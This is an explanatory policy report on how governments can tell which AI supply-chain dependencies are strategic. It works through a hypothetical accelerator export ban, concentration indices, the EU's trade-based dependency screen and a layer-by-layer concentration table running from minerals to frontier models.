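# How governments can tell which AI supply dependencies need their attention

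## When a dependency is beyond the reach of a single project

An AI system depends on many physical and digital inputs, and most organisations that use AI make almost none of them. A hospital may rent a model from a developer, which rents computers from a data-centre operator. The operator buys chips from a designer, which pays other firms to manufacture them using materials from several countries. Firms near the source of this chain are called upstream, and those nearer the final user are called downstream. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents for such links and found about 9,700 organisations. The links are more like a web than a line, since many firms are both supplier and customer, and users' data often flow back to the developers.

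Most supply links between two firms can break without anyone else noticing, but a few are strategic dependencies. A country has a strategic dependency when it relies on an outside supplier or state for an input whose loss would do national harm and which it could not replace in time. All other dependencies should be handled at the project level, where a single programme, firm or agency can use contracts, stocks, redesign and second suppliers. A government that treats every input as strategic will spend money on inputs that buyers would have secured themselves, and will have less left for those that buyers can't secure.

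### From refined metal to trained model

Policymakers have no agreed definition of where the AI supply chain begins and ends. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, warns that a very broad definition weakens any attempt to set priorities, while a narrow one misses risks. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, arranges the inputs as a stack in which each layer feeds the next. In roughly that order, the main ones are:

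1. Refined minerals such as gallium, silicon metal, tungsten and copper start the chain, and the refineries tend to sit in fewer countries than the mines.
2. Chip materials include silicon wafers and the process materials with which a plant builds circuits on them.
3. Fabrication is the printing of those circuits, which at the leading edge requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes.
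4. High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and three firms supply all of it.
5. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory chips into one working AI accelerator, the specialised chip on which developers train and run models.
6. Data centres house accelerators by the thousand and turn them into compute, the processing capacity that developers own or rent from cloud companies.
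7. Electricity runs the chips and their cooling, and in the United States a typical new generator waits about five years for a connection to the grid.
8. Models are the trained programs themselves, and the most capable general-purpose ones at a given time go by the name of frontier models.
9. Training data are the text, images, audio and human-labelled examples from which a model learns.

### What a project manager can do

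Suppliers often disappear, and large buyers have routines for dealing with it. The US defence guidebook on vanishing parts lists nine remedies, for which Mandelbaum and Patterson (2022) give average costs in 2021 dollars. Approving an existing part costs $1,165, buying enough of a part to last for the rest of the programme costs $5,928, and fitting a simple substitute costs $14,247. Developing a new source costs $742,333, and redesigning or replacing a complex system costs about $11.7 million. These figures are estimates from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), adjusted for inflation, and their margins of error are wide. The original estimate for a new source, for example, was $655,411, with a 95% confidence interval from $437,600 to $873,200. Even so, one programme office could plausibly pay for the most expensive remedy from its own budget.

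In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry in a country that makes no advanced chips is building a system that reads satellite images and intercepted radio traffic and drafts warnings for analysts. It has ordered 4,000 accelerators. After 1,500 have arrived, the government of the territory where the packaging plant is located suspends all accelerator exports. The project manager has five obvious options.

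The natural first step is to look for a second supplier. Another chip designer sells a comparable accelerator, but its deliveries have stopped too because the same plant packages its chips.

The manager may have stockpiled some accelerators. A stockpile will cover breakdowns and keep the existing system running, perhaps for years, but it won't cover growth. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months over the deep-learning era. If the ministry's needs grew at that rate, a reserve large enough for this year's training run would meet a quarter of next year's needs.

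The contract has a penalty for late delivery, but such clauses are meant to discipline a supplier that could have delivered and did not. The standard US procurement clause *Excusable Delays* (1984) releases a contractor from default when the cause is beyond its control and it is not at fault. Its examples include acts of the government, epidemics and strikes, and a foreign export ban would probably fall under the clause's general wording. Even if the penalty did apply, the ministry would receive money but still lack the accelerators.

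Redesign means moving the system to a different kind of processor. Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, sells its chips together with its own programming platform, CUDA. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, describe CUDA as the industry standard and a reason customers find it costly to leave Nvidia. The engineers could rewrite the software, but they would then need thousands of the replacement processors, and any processor of similar power is likely to need the same fabrication and packaging as Nvidia's.

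The remaining remedy, a smaller model that would run on the 1,500 accelerators in hand, comes closest to working. For sorting images, a smaller model may be nearly as good, and if so the ministry has a delay and a budget problem but no strategic dependency. A smaller model won't be enough if the analysts need abilities that only a much larger one has, or if an adversary with an uninterrupted supply keeps improving its own system.

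### Why the remedies fail

The second supplier didn't help because both suppliers relied on one source further up the chain. The Australian Productivity Commission's *Vulnerable Supply Chains* (2021) separates firm-level risk, where one company's supply breaks down, from market-level risk, where every company's does. Patients can switch brands if one brand of the antibiotic amoxicillin runs out, but the country may have a serious problem if all of them do. A buyer's tools mostly address firm-level risk. AI suppliers often do share a source. Akimitsu puts Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company's share of the advanced packaging used in accelerators at about 90%. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), contrasts AI with oil, which a country can buy on several world markets, whereas one or two firms control several layers of AI.

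The manager may also not know that the source is shared. Baldwin and Freeman, in *Global supply chain risk and resilience*, name poor visibility along supply chains as a risk in its own right. Firms can improve their visibility. The network-equipment company Cisco rebuilt its supplier tracking after Hurricane Katrina, and when a tsunami struck Japan in 2011, it identified more than 300 affected suppliers and 7,000 affected parts within twelve hours. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* (2026), which recounts the episode, adds that Cisco found alternatives where it needed them. If no alternatives had existed, better tracking would not have created them.

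Whether a replacement exists depends largely on how hard the product is to make. In 1997 a fire stopped production of a brake valve that Toyota bought from a single source. The company recruited thirty-six other manufacturers, including a sewing-machine maker that had never produced a car part, and within five days its Japanese operation was back to 14,000 cars a day. After the 2011 tsunami, by contrast, American affiliates of Japanese firms found almost no substitutes for the specialised parts they had been importing, and their output fell nearly one for one with imports. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* puts the resulting decline in US manufacturing at 1%. Leading-edge chips are like those specialised parts, because manufacturers from other industries cannot step in to make them. A new plant costs billions of dollars, roughly a thousand times the most expensive remedy in the defence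 guidebook, and takes years to build and bring up to standard.

Offering more money doesn't help much either. Akimitsu uses a standard result from cost theory to show that when an input's price rises by a small percentage, the cost of the finished product rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. Suppose a metal accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip. If its price goes up tenfold, and the chip needs as much of it as before, the chip costs only 0.9% more. Almost any buyer would pay that, but if no metal is available, the chip can't be made at any price. For small but indispensable inputs, the danger is therefore losing the supply, and a buyer who watches only prices may see very little warning before that happens.

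In the invented case the obstacle was also legal. The packaging plant was undamaged and its owner was willing to sell, but neither a ministry's project manager nor a private firm has the standing to negotiate an export licence with a foreign government. Only a government can try to change the licensing decision through diplomacy, pressure, an exchange of concessions or a joint position with other importing countries.

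The last reason for failure is that firms have too little incentive to prepare in advance. Suppose the packaging firm could have kept a spare production line in another country for $50 million a year. The line would have saved the firm an expected $20 million a year in lost profits, and saved its customers, and their customers, an expected $200 million. The firm doesn't build it, although everyone together would have been $170 million a year better off. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* calls this gap the resilience externality, because a firm pays the full cost of its reliability but receives only part of the benefit. The customers could share the cost, but each would prefer that the others paid. Capponi and co-authors reach a similar result in a model of supply networks, in which upstream firms build too little capacity because market power and missing markets keep them from capturing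 its full value to society.

This argument has limits, some of which its advocates concede. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* describes the direct evidence as scant and reasons partly from other externalities. It also notes an opposing incentive: a firm may spend on reliability to take sales from rivals during a crisis, which benefits the firm more than everyone else. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) show that private spending on resilience can exceed what is best for society under some patterns of demand, in which case a government should discourage firms from adding suppliers. Underinsurance is therefore likely but not universal. The argument is strongest for bottleneck products, such as packaging and lithography, where one failure stops many buyers at once.

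### Counting the suppliers

All this makes the number of suppliers important, and a simple count is misleading when one of them is far larger than the rest. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share as a fraction of the market, s₂ the second's, and so on. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%. When shares are in per cent, the factor of 10,000 is not needed, and the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A hypothetical market in which one firm has 90% and two others have 5% each would have an index of 8,100 + 25 + 25 = 8,150.

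Some studies leave out the factor of 10,000, so the index runs from near 0 to 1. On that scale the two markets score 0.26 and 0.815. The index is often easiest to read as the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is the maximum divided by the index. The first market is about as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal-sized suppliers, and the second as one with 1.2.

US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Macheel (2024) notes that the threshold was 2,500 under the 2010 guidelines, and that its purpose is to help officials decide which mergers to examine. It was not meant to show whether a country could survive the loss of a supplier. Both example markets exceed it, although a buyer in the first who lost a supplier could turn to three other firms.

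Macheel's main caution is that the result depends on where the analyst draws the edges of the market. For supply security, measuring only one step of the supply chain can also mislead. Suppose the four firms in the first market design accelerators, and all four depend on the dominant firm in the second market for packaging. An analyst who measures only the designers gets 2,600, which suggests a fair amount of choice, and misses the lack of choice in packaging. Analysts have to calculate the index at each step, and even then it doesn't show how long a replacement would take or who might want to cut the supply.

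### How states turn a central position into power

In the invented case, a government stopped the exports on purpose. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how governments come to have that power. It starts with the shape of economic networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or firms, and the ties between them. New entrants tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a payment system or platform is more useful the more people use it, and because well-connected nodes learn faster. Over time, a few nodes become hubs through which most of the traffic passes. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit. Once the hubs exist, no user gains by leaving unless many others leave at the same time.

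A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. More generally, a chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers or states control and that buyers cannot bypass. Weaponization is a state's deliberate use of such control to coerce others.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. According to Lawfare, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist groups' funding after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks.

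Farrell and Newman set two conditions. The state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, alone or with allies, and it needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. They find that in internet communications the United States had institutions that could make companies hand over information but none that could cut other countries out, so it could only monitor them. For a chip plant, the equivalent institution is an export-licensing system, which many governments already have.

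How far the theory applies to physical goods is less certain. Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet, and say only that similar things seem to be happening in supply chains. They exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, also sets a high bar for goods. A country needs something near a monopoly, rather than just the lead in a market, such as Nvidia's share of more than 85% of the AI chip market or China's roughly 90% share of rare-earth refining.

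Another objection, from older theories of interdependence, is that dependence usually runs both ways and that this restrains everyone. In the Productivity Commission's example, Australia sends over 80% of its iron ore to China, and China buys over two thirds of the world's iron ore imports. Both would suffer from a break in trade, so neither has much reason to cause one. Farrell and Newman reply that networks have tended to grow more lopsided over time. But *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later essay by Farrell, describes a world in which other powers have found their own chokepoints to use against the United States. This partly restores mutual exposure, though in a tenser form than the older theorists had in mind. Mutual exposure gives little protection to a country with no chokepoint of its own.

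### A working test

This report draws the following five questions from several published screens, none of which contains all five. A dependency counts as strategic when the answers show that it is essential, concentrated, slow to replace, vulnerable to a cut-off and beyond the means of any one buyer.

1. Is the input essential? The Productivity Commission asks whether an industry that meets basic needs uses the product. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, ask more broadly about national security, the wider economy and future innovation.

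2. Do a few suppliers or states control the supply? The HHI belongs here, at every step of the chain. The Productivity Commission uses a simpler rule, under which the main supplier provides over 80% of a country's imports of a product and the main exporter over 50% of world exports.

3. Can buyers replace the input in time? This is substitutability, and it comes from the Commission's last stage, in which experts judge whether users could switch or do without over a disruption of six months. "In time" means before stocks run out. If the invented ministry has spare accelerators for eight months and a new packaging plant takes three years, the gap is 28 months. Adaptive capacity, the ability of buyers and markets to find other supplies, substitutes or savings, can shorten it.

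4. Can a state's decision or a common shock cut the supply off? The first half comes from Farrell and Newman and the second from the evidence on the 2011 tsunami. The question also covers an indirect dependency, where the supplier is friendly but is itself exposed to coercion, blockade, sabotage or state failure.

5. Is the remedy beyond any single buyer? The Commission holds that firms should normally manage their own risks, and that governments may have a role where a disruption harms third parties or national security. The research on underinsurance explains why firms might leave such risks uncovered.

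Asking the questions in this order saves work, and so does requiring a dependency to meet all of them. When the Commission tried its own screen on 5,950 imported products, 1,327 had a dominant supplier. Only 292 of those came from a source that also dominated world exports, and fewer than half of the 292 were used in essential industries. Sparkling wine, toys and festive decorations were among the products that looked vulnerable on trade figures alone. The European Union screens its imports with three different criteria. The Hoover Institution uses a rubric with four layers and says a rating of high criticality "must be earned". Criticality here means how much harm the loss of an input would do, compared with other losses, once people have adapted.

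Some of the answers will be matters of judgement, especially the third, because nobody knows exactly how fast an industry will adapt until it has to. A dependency that meets all five conditions is a problem for government, but government may not be able to solve it. Sim and colleagues rate British reliance on large American cloud companies as severe and important, but advise against building a national replacement. UKCloud, a British-owned provider, collapsed, and Britain accounts for only about 3% of world demand for cloud services, too little to dictate terms. Sim and colleagues instead recommend common technical standards and separate protection for the most sensitive uses, which would leave most of the dependency in place.

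## The European Union's screen of traded products

Two questions in the working test can be addressed by calculation: whether a few suppliers control an input, and whether buyers can replace it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has made these calculations for almost every kind of good that the EU imports. It began after protective equipment and ventilators ran short in the COVID-19 pandemic and the EU's heads of government asked for a survey of strategic dependencies. The Commission's *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021) describes the first version of the screen, and Commission economists published a revised version in 2023.

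### Three conditions

Customs offices around the world sort goods by a shared list of six-digit codes, the Harmonized System, which makes trade in more than 5,000 products comparable across countries. The Commission looked for products that met three conditions at once, all measured in money and not in weight:

1. **Concentrated imports:** HHI > 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, where each share is one outside country's part of the EU's imports from outside the bloc. The threshold is equivalent to 2.5 equal-sized suppliers.
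2. **Weight in demand:** imports from outside the EU ÷ all imports by member states, including those from each other > 0.5.
3. **Little capacity to replace them:** imports from outside the EU ÷ all exports by member states, including those to each other > 1. Exports stand in for production, because European production statistics have too many gaps at this level of detail.

Suppose that in one year the EU imports €500 million of a process gas for chip plants from outside the bloc: €350 million from country A, €100 million from B and €50 million from C. Member states also sell €200 million of the gas to each other and €150 million to the rest of the world. These invented figures give the following results:

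| Condition | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated imports | 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 0.54 | above 0.4 |
| Weight in demand | 500 ÷ (500 + 200) | 0.71 | above 0.5 |
| Little capacity to replace | 500 ÷ (200 + 150) | 1.43 | above 1 |

The gas meets all three conditions, so it goes on the list.

In the real trade figures for 2018, about 390 products did the same. The Commission then kept only those in industries it considered sensitive, such as health, energy, electronics and defence, which left 137. These made up about 6% of the value of EU imports from outside the bloc, and China supplied 52% of that value. Ninety-nine of them were raw or processed materials and chemicals. The Commission left the decision about which of the 137 were truly strategic to case-by-case discussion with member states and industry.

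It singled out 34 of them as more vulnerable, using two further tests. First, a few countries had to dominate world exports of the product, leaving the EU with few alternative suppliers. Second, the average price of imports had to differ from that of EU exports by at least 30%, since a gap that large suggests that European factories make something different under the same trade code.

Any product that meets the third main condition also meets the second, so the three conditions amount to two. If imports from outside the EU exceed all EU exports, they also exceed the exports that member states send each other. Those exports are also the member states' imports from each other, so outside imports must be more than half of all imports. Vicard and Wibaux (2023), in *EU Strategic Dependencies*, a brief for the French economics institute CEPII, applied the three conditions to 4,726 products traded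 in 2019. The first held for 1,374 products, the second for 1,564, the third for 773 and all three for 353.

The thresholds are also partly arbitrary. The Commission set its concentration threshold at 0.4, although economists often treat 0.25 as high. Vicard and Wibaux note that in similar exercises the French Treasury used 0.5 and the research network CESifo used 0.33.

### From 137 products to 204

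Arjona, Connell and Herghelegiu (2023) present the revised method in *Una metodología actualizada para detectar las dependencias estratégicas de la UE* ("An updated methodology for detecting the EU's strategic dependencies"). The revision makes three changes.

The first deals with goods that only pass through a country on their way to the EU. If a Chinese product reached Europe through three other countries, the older data could show three suppliers instead of one. The data could also show a single supplier when goods from many countries arrived through one trading hub. Re-exports also inflate the EU's own exports, and therefore its apparent ability to make the product. When Arjona and colleagues reran the 2021 exercise with data that separate out re-exports, the number of dependent products rose by about 27%.

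The second change uses four years of data, 2017 to 2020, instead of one. A product now counts if it met the conditions in 2020 or in at least two of the three years before. Under the third change, passing the thresholds is no longer enough. Arjona and colleagues also rank all products on each of the three indicators, average the ranks, and keep only products that are over the thresholds and in the top tenth by average rank.

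Of 5,400 products, 564 qualified. Arjona and colleagues then removed 360 that they judged not to be sensitive, including whisky, umbrellas and Christmas lights. The remaining 204 account for about 9.2% of the value of imports from outside the EU and include silicon, rare-earth metals, permanent magnets, laptops and mobile phones. The list depends heavily on judgement. For example, it includes video games on the grounds that the skills of the people who make them are useful in other industries.

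About 70% of the products on the 2021 list, roughly 96, remained on the revised list of 204, so more than half of the revised list was new. Because the years, data, product codes and rules had all changed, it is hard to say how many of the additions reflect a change in Europe's actual position.

*DG GROW's Supply Chain Analytics Hub* (Arjona, Connell and colleagues, 2025), a brief for officials from the member states, still gives 204 as the latest count. The underlying trade data therefore stop in 2020, before the boom in generative AI. *Industrial sovereignty* (Mealha, 2026), written for Euronews, reports a newer analysis from the Centre for Economic Policy Research. That analysis finds that China is the main source of the EU's dependent products, accounting for about €206 billion of the €404 billion that the EU spends on them.

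### Products that come and go

A strategic dependency should last for years, because a government can't build a factory or negotiate a trade agreement quickly enough to address a brief one. Vicard and Wibaux tested whether products stay on the list, using the 2021 conditions without the selection of sensitive industries. About one in five of the products that qualified in 2018 no longer did in 2019. (They report 22%, but their count of 60 products out of 334 gives 18%.) Of the products that qualified in 2014, 46% did not qualify five years later.

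The invented gas would drop off the list if buyers moved €100 million of orders from country A to B and C. The shares would become 50, 35 and 15%, and the concentration score would fall to 0.395, which is below the threshold, even though country A would still provide half of the EU's outside supply. Of the 60 real products that dropped off the list in 2019, 37 had fallen below the concentration threshold and 32 below the replacement threshold, including some that had fallen below both.

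Some of this turnover may be good news because, as Vicard and Wibaux point out, a single country or firm has less power to disrupt buyers who keep changing their sources. But their best example, solar panels, is less reassuring. Panels qualified from 2010 to 2012, dropped off the list, and returned in 2019. The EU had imposed a tariff on Chinese panels in December 2013 and lifted it in September 2018. While the tariff lasted, it held down imports and hid the dependence.

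Prices can have the same effect, because the screen measures trade in money. Mealha reports that the EU's spending on imported solar panels fell from €19.7 billion in 2023 to €10.9 billion in 2024 because Chinese prices collapsed, not because volumes fell. China supplied 98% of the imports in 2024. If EU exports had stayed level, the score for the third condition would have dropped by 45% with no change in who made Europe's panels.

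Vicard and Wibaux suggested measuring over several years, which Arjona and colleagues had begun to do a few months earlier. This helps with products that dip below a threshold for one year, but not with those that rise above one briefly in 2020, a pandemic year, because qualifying in that year alone is enough. Slightly under half of the 564 products qualified in all four years, and these are the most likely to be lasting dependencies.

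### Measuring harm instead of concentration

Two economists at the Université libre de Bruxelles think that the Commission is measuring the wrong thing. High concentration does little damage if buyers can easily switch, and moderate concentration may do a lot if they can't. Consonni and Magerman (2026), in *Quantifying Strategic Dependence*, instead estimate how much the cost of living would rise if an import became more expensive. For each product and country, their Strategic Dependency Index multiplies two numbers:

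index = the product's share of total spending × the response of its industry's price level to the product's price

The first number comes from trade data and national accounts, and covers spending by firms as well as households. The second requires a model of how buyers choose between supplying countries, and between the varieties that each country sells. Consonni and Magerman fitted the model to nearly 48 million observations from 2002 to 2021. Because demand also affects prices, they isolated price changes that begin with the supplier by looking at what each exporting country charged customers outside the EU. They found that a 1% price rise reduces EU imports from that country by about 2.3% on average. The reduction is 1.3% for transport equipment, where switching is hard, and 4.3% for basic metals.

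Crude petroleum ranks first, with a score of 0.367, followed by liquefied natural gas with 0.045 and iron ore with 0.037. Consonni and Magerman interpret petroleum's score to mean that a 10% price rise would increase the EU's cost of living by 3.7%, but that can't be right given their own figures. Petroleum accounts for 2.82% of spending, so paying 10% more for the same amount would add only about 0.28% to the total bill. The scores fit the rest of their table if they are percentages, which would make the effect about 0.04%. The ranking is the same either way.

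Only four of the top 30 products in this ranking meet the Commission's three conditions. Iron ore, refined copper, aluminium oxide and natural gas fail because their concentration scores are below 0.4. Many foods and textiles meet the conditions even though buyers could replace them fairly easily. The Commission removes most foods and textiles when it selects the sensitive industries, which makes this second mismatch less serious.

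The ranking is also more stable than the Commission's list. Of its top 30 products in 2019, 22 were already in the top 30 in 2002, whereas only 23% of the products that met the Commission's conditions in 2002 still met them in 2019. Some of that stability arises because Consonni and Magerman apply the same estimates of buyers' willingness to switch, calculated over the whole period, to both years.

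A more basic problem for AI is that the index gives low scores to anything on which the economy spends little, and many inputs at the start of the AI supply chain are cheap. Silicon of less than 99.99% purity, which refiners purify for chipmaking, scores about 40,000 times lower than petroleum. As Akimitsu's cost argument showed, the danger with such inputs is that the supply stops, which an index of price rises barely captures. Consonni and Magerman acknowledge that they leave out knock-on effects through supply chains, and expect that including them would mostly reinforce their ranking. That is plausible for oil and metals, but for chip materials almost all of the harm would be knock-on effects. The Commission's cruder screen does include silicon.

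### The Commission's case for its screen

The 2021 document describes its results as preliminary and not exhaustive, and says that trade figures can't show which dependencies are strategic. On this view, the screen reduces 5,000 products to a number that experts can examine one by one, and an index that needs a model of consumer demand would be a complicated way to do that. According to Arjona and colleagues' 2025 brief, analysts in Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain have adapted the method, and the European Central Bank has used it too.

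The Commission has also added tools that cover some of the gaps. The 2023 method tries to find products with no alternative source anywhere by looking for single points of failure, where a few countries dominate world exports and many others rely on them. About 19% of the 204 products are in the riskiest tenth of all traded goods on this measure. A separate warning system, SCAN, follows customs records almost in real time. It raises an alert when a product's import price rises while the quantity falls, or when the price rises faster than the quantity. The Commission has used SCAN to watch the semiconductor supply chain.

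A third tool, the External Vulnerability Index, combines trade concentration with measures of competitive strength. On a scale from 0 to 1, it puts vulnerability in semiconductors in 2023 at 0.22 for the EU, 0.20 for the United States and 0.18 for China. China therefore appears the least vulnerable of the three, even though American export controls were restricting its access to the most advanced AI chips at the time. These results call for caution because the index is based on trade that took place, so it has trouble capturing the effect of export bans.

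### What customs data miss about AI

All of these tools cover physical goods, but much of what AI users buy is a service. Suppose a hospital in Lyon rents compute from an American company's data centre in Frankfurt. Customs officers recorded the servers when they entered the EU, perhaps years ago, and have had nothing to record since. The company could still end the service tomorrow. The same is true of downloaded software and access to a frontier model. The European Commission says that sufficiently detailed trade statistics for services don't exist. Consonni and Magerman say cloud computing and chip design may be extremely concentrated and very hard to replace, but their data don't cover either market.

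Where AI does depend on goods, the product codes are often too broad. The six-digit system has one code for "processors and controllers", so an AI accelerator chip can share it with the controller in a washing machine. If the EU imported €10 billion of accelerators and €5 billion of simpler processors from outside, and its own chipmakers exported €20 billion of processors for cars and factories, the third score would be 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. That score suggests that Europe could replace its imports, even though a plant that makes car chips can't make accelerators. The Commission's price comparison might reveal the difference, but in 2021 the Commission applied it only to products already on the list.

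The screen also measures concentration by country rather than by company. If a single firm controlled the EU's whole supply of a product and shipped it equally from plants in three countries, the concentration score would be 0.33, below the threshold. Nor does the screen distinguish between foreign-owned and European-owned factories inside the EU, since both add to EU exports in the same way. The Commission notes that ownership may matter, and that no EU-wide data exist on where firms make particular products.

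Customs records also don't show where a product's components were made. The 2023 correction for re-exports accounts for a chip that passes through another country unchanged, but not for one that a factory there has built into a server. If the EU bought its servers from five countries and all five used processors from the same plant, its server supply would look well diversified despite depending on that plant. This is the indirect dependency from the working test, and finding it requires information from companies about their suppliers' suppliers.

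The Commission knows about most of these gaps. Alongside the 2021 screen, it published separate expert reviews of semiconductors and cloud computing, and it later reviewed cybersecurity. The EU's attention to AI inputs therefore comes more from expert judgement than from the three conditions.

### Lists without a ranking

By 2026 the debate had shifted from how the EU makes its lists to how it uses them. The list of 204 products gives silicon, laptops and surgical gloves the same status, so a finance minister with money for only one of them could not use it to choose. The measure of single points of failure sorts products by how fragile their global supply is, but not by how much harm losing that supply would do.

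*Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the EU's latest strategy treats a dependency of roughly 60% as high-risk. This threshold doesn't rank dependencies either, and it doesn't always agree with the older screen. If one country provides 60% of the EU's outside supply of a product, the concentration score is 0.52 when a single other country provides the rest, but only a little over 0.36 when many small suppliers do. The product would be high-risk by the new standard in both cases, but would exceed the old threshold only in the first.

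Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) makes a broader criticism in *EU needs to better anticipate economic security risks* (2026), calling for more coherent methods of assessing risk and for continuous monitoring instead of occasional reviews. It also credits the EU with understanding economic security much better than it did a few years ago. A Carnegie Endowment paper from the same year compares its analysis with the Commission's and adds geopolitical implications. This addition matters because the three conditions do not distinguish hostile suppliers from allies.

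To set priorities, the EU would first have to judge how much harm losing a product would cause, and then which remedies could work. If several other countries make the product, trade agreements and better information for importers may be enough. If a substitute exists or is within reach, research funding makes sense. Expensive and divisive tools, such as large subsidies, tariffs and "buy European" rules, would be for products with neither other sources nor substitutes. The Commission has had rough measures of both since 2021, in the two tests it used to pick out its 34 most vulnerable products. Advanced accelerators would probably fall into the group with neither, and the EU would then have to decide whether losing them would do enough harm to justify using those tools.

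## Concentration measured across the AI supply chain

The European screen doesn't separate AI accelerators from washing machine controllers, because the two can share a customs code. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, avoids this problem by treating each step in making an AI system as a separate market and calculating an HHI for it. This allows services such as cloud computing to be compared with metals on the same scale. The last column below converts each HHI into the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers.

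| Layer | Unit | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Companies | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Companies | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Companies | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Companies | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Companies | 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
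| Gallium production | Countries | 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |

The figure for models is from July 2026, and the others are from 2025. Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest near the final user and rises steeply towards the raw materials. If so, regulators have been looking for monopoly in the wrong markets, because model use and cloud computing both fall below the US threshold of 1,800.

Concentration rises unevenly along the supply chain. Akimitsu doesn't score two important steps because only the leader's share is available: one firm sells about 86% of AI accelerators, and Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge fabrication. But the packaging score of 8,100 is 90 squared, and the same calculation gives at least 7,396 for accelerators and 8,464 for fabrication. Cloud companies buy accelerators directly, so the big jump comes one step upstream of the cloud. Scores then fall for design software and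 memory. Copper mining, near the far end of the chain, scores 1,206, about the same as model use.

### How the scores are built

The memory score is easy to reproduce from the market shares in LaPedus's *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*. In the third quarter of 2025, SK hynix had 57%, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. The squares of these shares add up to 4,174.

For cloud computing, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. The squares of these shares add up to the full score of 1,410, so the score leaves out more than a third of the market. Akimitsu deliberately squares only the shares of suppliers that a source names, because sources often lump small suppliers together. The others still count towards the market total, but they add nothing to the score, as if each were tiny. Any other way of dividing up the remainder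 would raise the score, so the published values are lower bounds.

The omission makes little difference here. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists six smaller companies with shares of 2 to 4%, and their squares would add only 53 points. A second rule keeps shares from being too large by having Akimitsu divide by the sum of the listed quantities when it exceeds the published world total. Neither rule protects against a wrong share. If the leading packaging firm had 80% of its market instead of 90%, the score would be 6,400.

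To show how far readers can trust each figure, Akimitsu attaches one of four confidence tiers:

- **Measured** figures come from a primary count or official statistics, such as the US Geological Survey's country shares for gallium.
- **Derived** figures are calculations from measured parts, such as a mineral's production index.
- **Modelled** figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining.
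- **Proxy** figures stand in for something that nobody has measured directly. Cloud revenue, for example, stands in for installed computing capacity.

The two lowest scores in the table, for models and cloud, are both proxies. The models score is especially weak because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers. A hospital or bank that buys directly from one developer doesn't appear in the figures. People who choose a service built for switching between models are also more likely than most to switch, so its data probably make the market look less concentrated than it is.

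Some of the shares are already out of date. The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026) reports that Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter. The new shares give a concentration score of about 3,913. Haranas's cloud figures for the third quarter of 2026 lower the top-three score from 1,410 to 1,293. Neither change alters the ranking. Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge fabrication is more doubtful, because Akimitsu labels it a 2025 figure but takes it from a report published in 2021.

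The scale has no score for electricity or training data. Electricity is left out because the main constraint is the wait for a grid connection. A region with fifty competing power companies would have a very low HHI even if no new data centre could be connected for years. Training data is also left out, although *The AI Supply Chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) lists it as one of five layers, alongside hardware, cloud infrastructure, models and applications.

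### Why a cheap input can stop production

A high score doesn't show how concentration would hurt a buyer. The obvious danger is a higher price, but as the earlier example of a metal in a chip showed, even a large price rise barely matters when the input is a tiny share of the product's cost. A few lines of algebra show why. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost, θ, is

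θ = px ÷ C

If the price rises by a small amount Δp, the manufacturer pays that much more for each of the x units of input, so the cost rises by xΔp. The manufacturer could also use a little less of the input. But it was already using the cheapest mix, so a small adjustment saves almost nothing. As a fraction of the original cost, the increase is

ΔC ÷ C = xΔp ÷ C = (px ÷ C) × (Δp ÷ p) = θ × (Δp ÷ p)

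When an input's price (p) rises, the product's cost (C) rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost (θ). Akimitsu writes this as ∂ln C/∂ln p = θ.

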